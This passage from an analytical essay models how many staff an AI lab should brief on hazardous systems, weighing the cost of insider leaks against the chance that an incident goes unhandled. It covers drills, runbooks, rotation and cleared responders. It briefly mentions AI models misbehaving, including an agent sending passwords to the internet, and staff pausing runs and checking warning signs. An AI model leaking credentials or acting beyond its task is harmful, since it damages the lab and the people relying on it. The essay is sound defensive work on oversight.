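Cases at AI companies are more relevant but too few for a reliable rate. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the Google engineer Linwei Ding stole more than 2,000 pages of AI trade secrets between about May 2022 and April 2023. OECD's *Ex-Google Engineer Convicted of Stealing AI Trade Secrets; Economic Espionage Charges Overturned* (2026) reports that a judge later overturned Ding's economic espionage convictions, finding too little evidence of intent to benefit China, but that the convictions for stealing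 trade secrets stand. Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) reports xAI's allegation that one of its first engineers stole secrets about Grok to take to OpenAI.

In October 2026, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer over a recording device the company had found behind a television in an executive meeting room, according to Constantin's *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US* (2026). No plea had been reported, and the engineer is presumed innocent. OpenAI says nobody took model weights, source code or customer data, and prosecutors have not said what the device recorded.

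Google, xAI and OpenAI had three known cases between them in about five years, two of them only allegations. That would be a rate of 0.1% a year if 600 people across the three companies knew such secrets. Google alone probably had more than that, which suggests the rate of known cases is below 0.1%. But companies may never discover the most successful thefts, so the true rate could be higher.

The recording device also reveals a problem with the formula, which assumes that only informed people leak. According to the complaint, the engineer had no authority to enter the room. If this is true, telling fewer people what happened in those meetings would not have prevented the recording, but securing the room better might have.

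It is also unclear what counts as a leak. According to The Straits Times, some of the violations OpenAI alleges against the three researchers it dismissed concerned an outside evaluator. Counting cases like these would raise the leak rate a lot but lower the average harm per leak, because a leak to an evaluator who has signed a confidentiality agreement is much less dangerous than a leak to a rival.

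### When another person stops being worth it

With n informed people, the expected cost each year is:

q × C_I × (1 − a)^n + n × p × C_L

The first part is the cost of incidents when nobody can respond, and the second is the cost of leaks. One more person reduces the chance that nobody responds by a × (1 − a)^n, and adds p × C_L to the expected cost of leaks. The lab should therefore keep adding people while:

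q × C_I × a × (1 − a)^n > p × C_L

With one incident a year and equal costs, the 16th person reduces the expected cost of incidents by 0.14% of C_I and raises the expected cost of leaks by 0.10% of C_I. The 17th would reduce the expected cost of incidents by only 0.0997% of C_I, slightly less than the added cost of leaks, so the best number is 16, although 17 is practically as good. Using the chance of at least one leak instead of the expected number of leaks would change the answer to 17.

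If a leak does ten times as much harm as an unhandled incident, each extra person adds 1% of C_I in harm from leaks. The tenth person prevents 1.2% of C_I in harm from unhandled incidents, but the 11th prevents only 0.85%, so the best number is 10.

It may seem odd that a tenfold increase in the cost of leaks removes only six people. Each new person reduces the remaining risk by 30%, so the benefit of adding people shrinks very quickly. It takes about six and a half people to make the benefit ten times smaller, and a tenfold change in anything else the formula multiplies therefore moves the answer by six or seven people:

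| Change to the inputs | Best number of people |
|---|---|
| None (q = 1, equal costs, p = 0.1%, a = 0.3) | 16 |
| A leak costs ten times as much as an incident | 10 |
| A leak costs 100 times as much | 4 |
| Ten urgent incidents a year | 23 |
| p = 0.0245%, the highest of Grimes's estimates | 20 |
| p = 0.0004%, the lowest | 32 |
| a = 0.6 | 7 |
| a = 0.15 | 31 |

Replacing the 0.1% leak rate with Grimes's lowest rate, which is about 245 times smaller, only doubles the best number of people. Halving the chance of reaching each person has almost the same effect. A lab that wants a better estimate should therefore find out how quickly its staff respond before spending much time guessing at leak rates. The assumption of one urgent incident a year may also be too low, since OpenAI published 19 cases of misbehaviour in 2026, though most were probably not emergencies.

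A lab that doesn't know whether a leak would be as bad as an incident or ten times as bad could settle on 13 people. Its expected loss would be about 17% above the minimum if the two are equally bad, and 9% above it if a leak is ten times as bad. In this model, choosing a moderately wrong number of people doesn't increase the expected loss much.

These results are for one specialism. When an incident needs all four specialisms, the same rule gives about 16 people in each, or 64 in all, if the costs are equal. If leaks cost ten times as much, it gives 10 in each, or 40 in all, and the chance of reaching someone in every specialism falls to 89%. The lab would accept sometimes lacking an expert, because preventing this would cost more in leaks than it saves.

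### People who are absent, or wrong, at the same time

The weakest assumption is that absences are independent. Colleagues in one city sleep at the same hours and take the same public holidays. If each person's chance of responding is 0.5 for half of the week and 0.1 for the other half, the average is still 0.3. But 13 people then give only an 87% chance of reaching someone, and the lab needs 38 for 99%.

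The best number also depends much more on how harmful a leak is. It is 38 when the harms are equal and 16 when a leak is ten times as harmful, because at night each person reduces the remaining risk by only 10%. The result that the number hardly changes holds only if people are fairly easy to reach. Putting a few people on call at night, or hiring some in another time zone, would help far more than informing another 25 people who sleep through the night.

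Several people can also make the same mistake. When OpenAI's on-call staff advised in June 2026 that the ExploitGym run could continue, colleagues with the same background would probably have agreed. If everyone in a group shares a wrong assumption in 5% of incidents, the group can't handle more than 95% of them, however many people it has. This hardly changes the best number of people, which is still 16 when the costs are equal, but those 16 protect the lab less than the formula suggests.

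### When more people make each one less useful

The formula also assumes that adding someone doesn't affect the others. Scott Sagan questioned this in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, written after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when experts were urging Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. He warned that more guards could mean less security, because guards may leave the work to one another, one of them may be helping the attackers, and managers who feel safer may take more risks. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated adding guards to a simple site, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses.

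Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, showed that a team's effectiveness depends heavily on exactly how each extra guard reduces everyone's effectiveness. In one of Sagan's examples, a single guard is 75% effective and each extra guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness, so a team of six is useless. If each extra guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, the team reaches about 92% with five guards and then slowly gets worse. With a multiplier of 0.95, it gets close to 100%. Bunn found no public data on which curve was right.

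The same thing could happen when a lab pages a large group, since each person may assume that somebody else will answer. Suppose someone paged alone has a 30% chance of responding, and each additional person makes everyone 5% less likely to respond. Then 13 people give a 90% chance of a response, instead of the 99% they would give if everyone stayed at 30%. The chance peaks at 91% with 18 people, then falls as more are paged. Making one person responsible for each alert avoids most of this problem. The formula also leaves out the time that experts spend briefing newcomers during an incident, so not everyone who knows about a problem should join the call.

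Bunn also gives reasons why extra people may help more than the simple formula suggests. A larger team can require two people to be present for any task in which one dishonest person could cause a catastrophe. A lab could apply this rule to copying model weights. But hiring quickly can mean weaker background checks, which would raise the leak rate for everyone who joins.

### Knowledge that fades and knowledge that is safe to share

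Someone who learned about a system a year ago may be reachable but no longer know enough to help, so counting everyone who once attended a briefing can overstate how prepared a lab is. If half the informed people are out of date at any time, the useful value of a falls from 0.3 to 0.15, and the lab needs 29 people instead of 13 for a 99% chance of reaching someone who can help in one specialism.

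The formula also treats every leak as equally harmful, although knowledge of warning signs is much less valuable to a thief than the weights. Suppose leaking a card of warning signs does a hundredth as much harm as an unhandled incident. Giving the card to 1,000 people would lead to about one leak a year, with an expected harm of 1% of an unhandled incident. With one incident a year, sharing the card would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of handling the incident by more than one percentage point. If leaking a training method did ten times as much harm as an unhandled incident, telling the same 1,000 people about it would do about as much harm each year as ten unhandled incidents, which no improvement in the response could justify.

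A lab therefore needs separate numbers for separate kinds of knowledge. By the same formula, the best number of responders for one specialism would be 29 if they needed only the information on the card, and 10 if they also needed to know the training method. The card can go to many more than 29 people because it also helps people who aren't responders notice incidents.

### Drills and runbooks

The easiest way to improve these estimates is to test them. Bunn recommended using exercises with mock attackers to measure how well guard forces of different sizes perform. The defenders know when a test is happening, so they are more alert than usual. Bunn also wanted independent teams to design these exercises, because guards were unlikely to take seriously the idea that they might shirk.

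A lab could page its informed staff at random hours without warning and count who responds within 30 minutes. If people answered 30 of 100 such pages, the true value of a would probably be between 0.21 and 0.39, and the lab would need between 10 and 20 people for a 99% chance that at least one responds. The lab should also record how often nobody answers. With 13 people and independent absences, that should happen in about one drill in 100, so two unanswered drills in the first ten would be good evidence that the absences are connected.

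OpenAI is adding automated probes that regularly check whether its security controls work. It could extend these checks to its staff by planting a harmless copy of a warning sign and seeing whether the person on call can be reached, recognises the sign and pauses the run.

Runbooks, which are written response instructions, may do more than anything else to reduce the number of informed people a lab needs. With a good runbook, the person on call can pause a run and save the logs without first understanding what the model is doing. OpenAI already lets staff who receive its most severe alerts end the experiments involved. Pausing the run may give specialists hours to respond instead of 30 minutes.

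If each specialist has an 80% chance of being able to respond within eight hours, having four people in each of the four specialisms gives a 99.4% chance of reaching at least one in every specialism. That requires 16 specialists instead of 68. A separate rota of eight people to carry out the runbook brings the total to 24, and those eight need access to very few protected secrets. This staffing is enough only if a pause stops the harm. A test can be paused with little disruption, but pausing a product that hospitals rely on could cause another emergency, and a pause can't retrieve passwords that an agent has already sent to the internet.

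### Rotation and cleared responders

Rotating people through on-call shifts or between teams keeps their knowledge up to date. It also allows specialisms to overlap, since someone who has worked in both alignment and security can cover either.

But rotation between teams increases the number of people who have ever known a secret. If a lab replaces all 16 people on a team every two years, 48 people will have been on it by the sixth year. If each person has a 0.1% chance of leaking the secret in a year, the yearly chance of a leak is 4.7%, compared with 1.6% for a fixed team of 16. Some of what the earlier members know will be out of date by then, so leaks from them may do less harm. A lab could rotate people quickly through jobs that need only hazard knowledge, and more slowly through those that need knowledge of training methods.

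A lab can also limit leaks by using cleared responders, people from outside the project whom it has already vetted and trained and who have signed confidentiality agreements. They know the hazards and the runbooks but see protected information only when an incident requires it. With ten insiders and six cleared responders, the chance of reaching someone within 30 minutes is 99.7%, compared with 97.2% for the insiders alone, and only the ten insiders know the secrets until an incident occurs. Responders remember what they see, so this protection weakens with each incident, and the lab should show them only the files they need.

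The lab also has to monitor its responders. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites a database in which guards committed 41% of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites. That is a share of thefts, not a rate per guard, so it can't be used to estimate p. But it is a good reason to log what responders open and to make their access expire when the incident ends.

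Some cleared responders could come from other companies. After the July incident, OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to check its main findings. In a post about outside testing, OpenAI writes that third-party assessors give it additional protection against "self-confirmation". Outsiders are most valuable when insiders share a wrong assumption. If that happens in 5% of incidents and an outsider catches half of those mistakes, the lab can handle up to 97.5% of its incidents well. Adding ten insiders instead would leave the limit at 95%.
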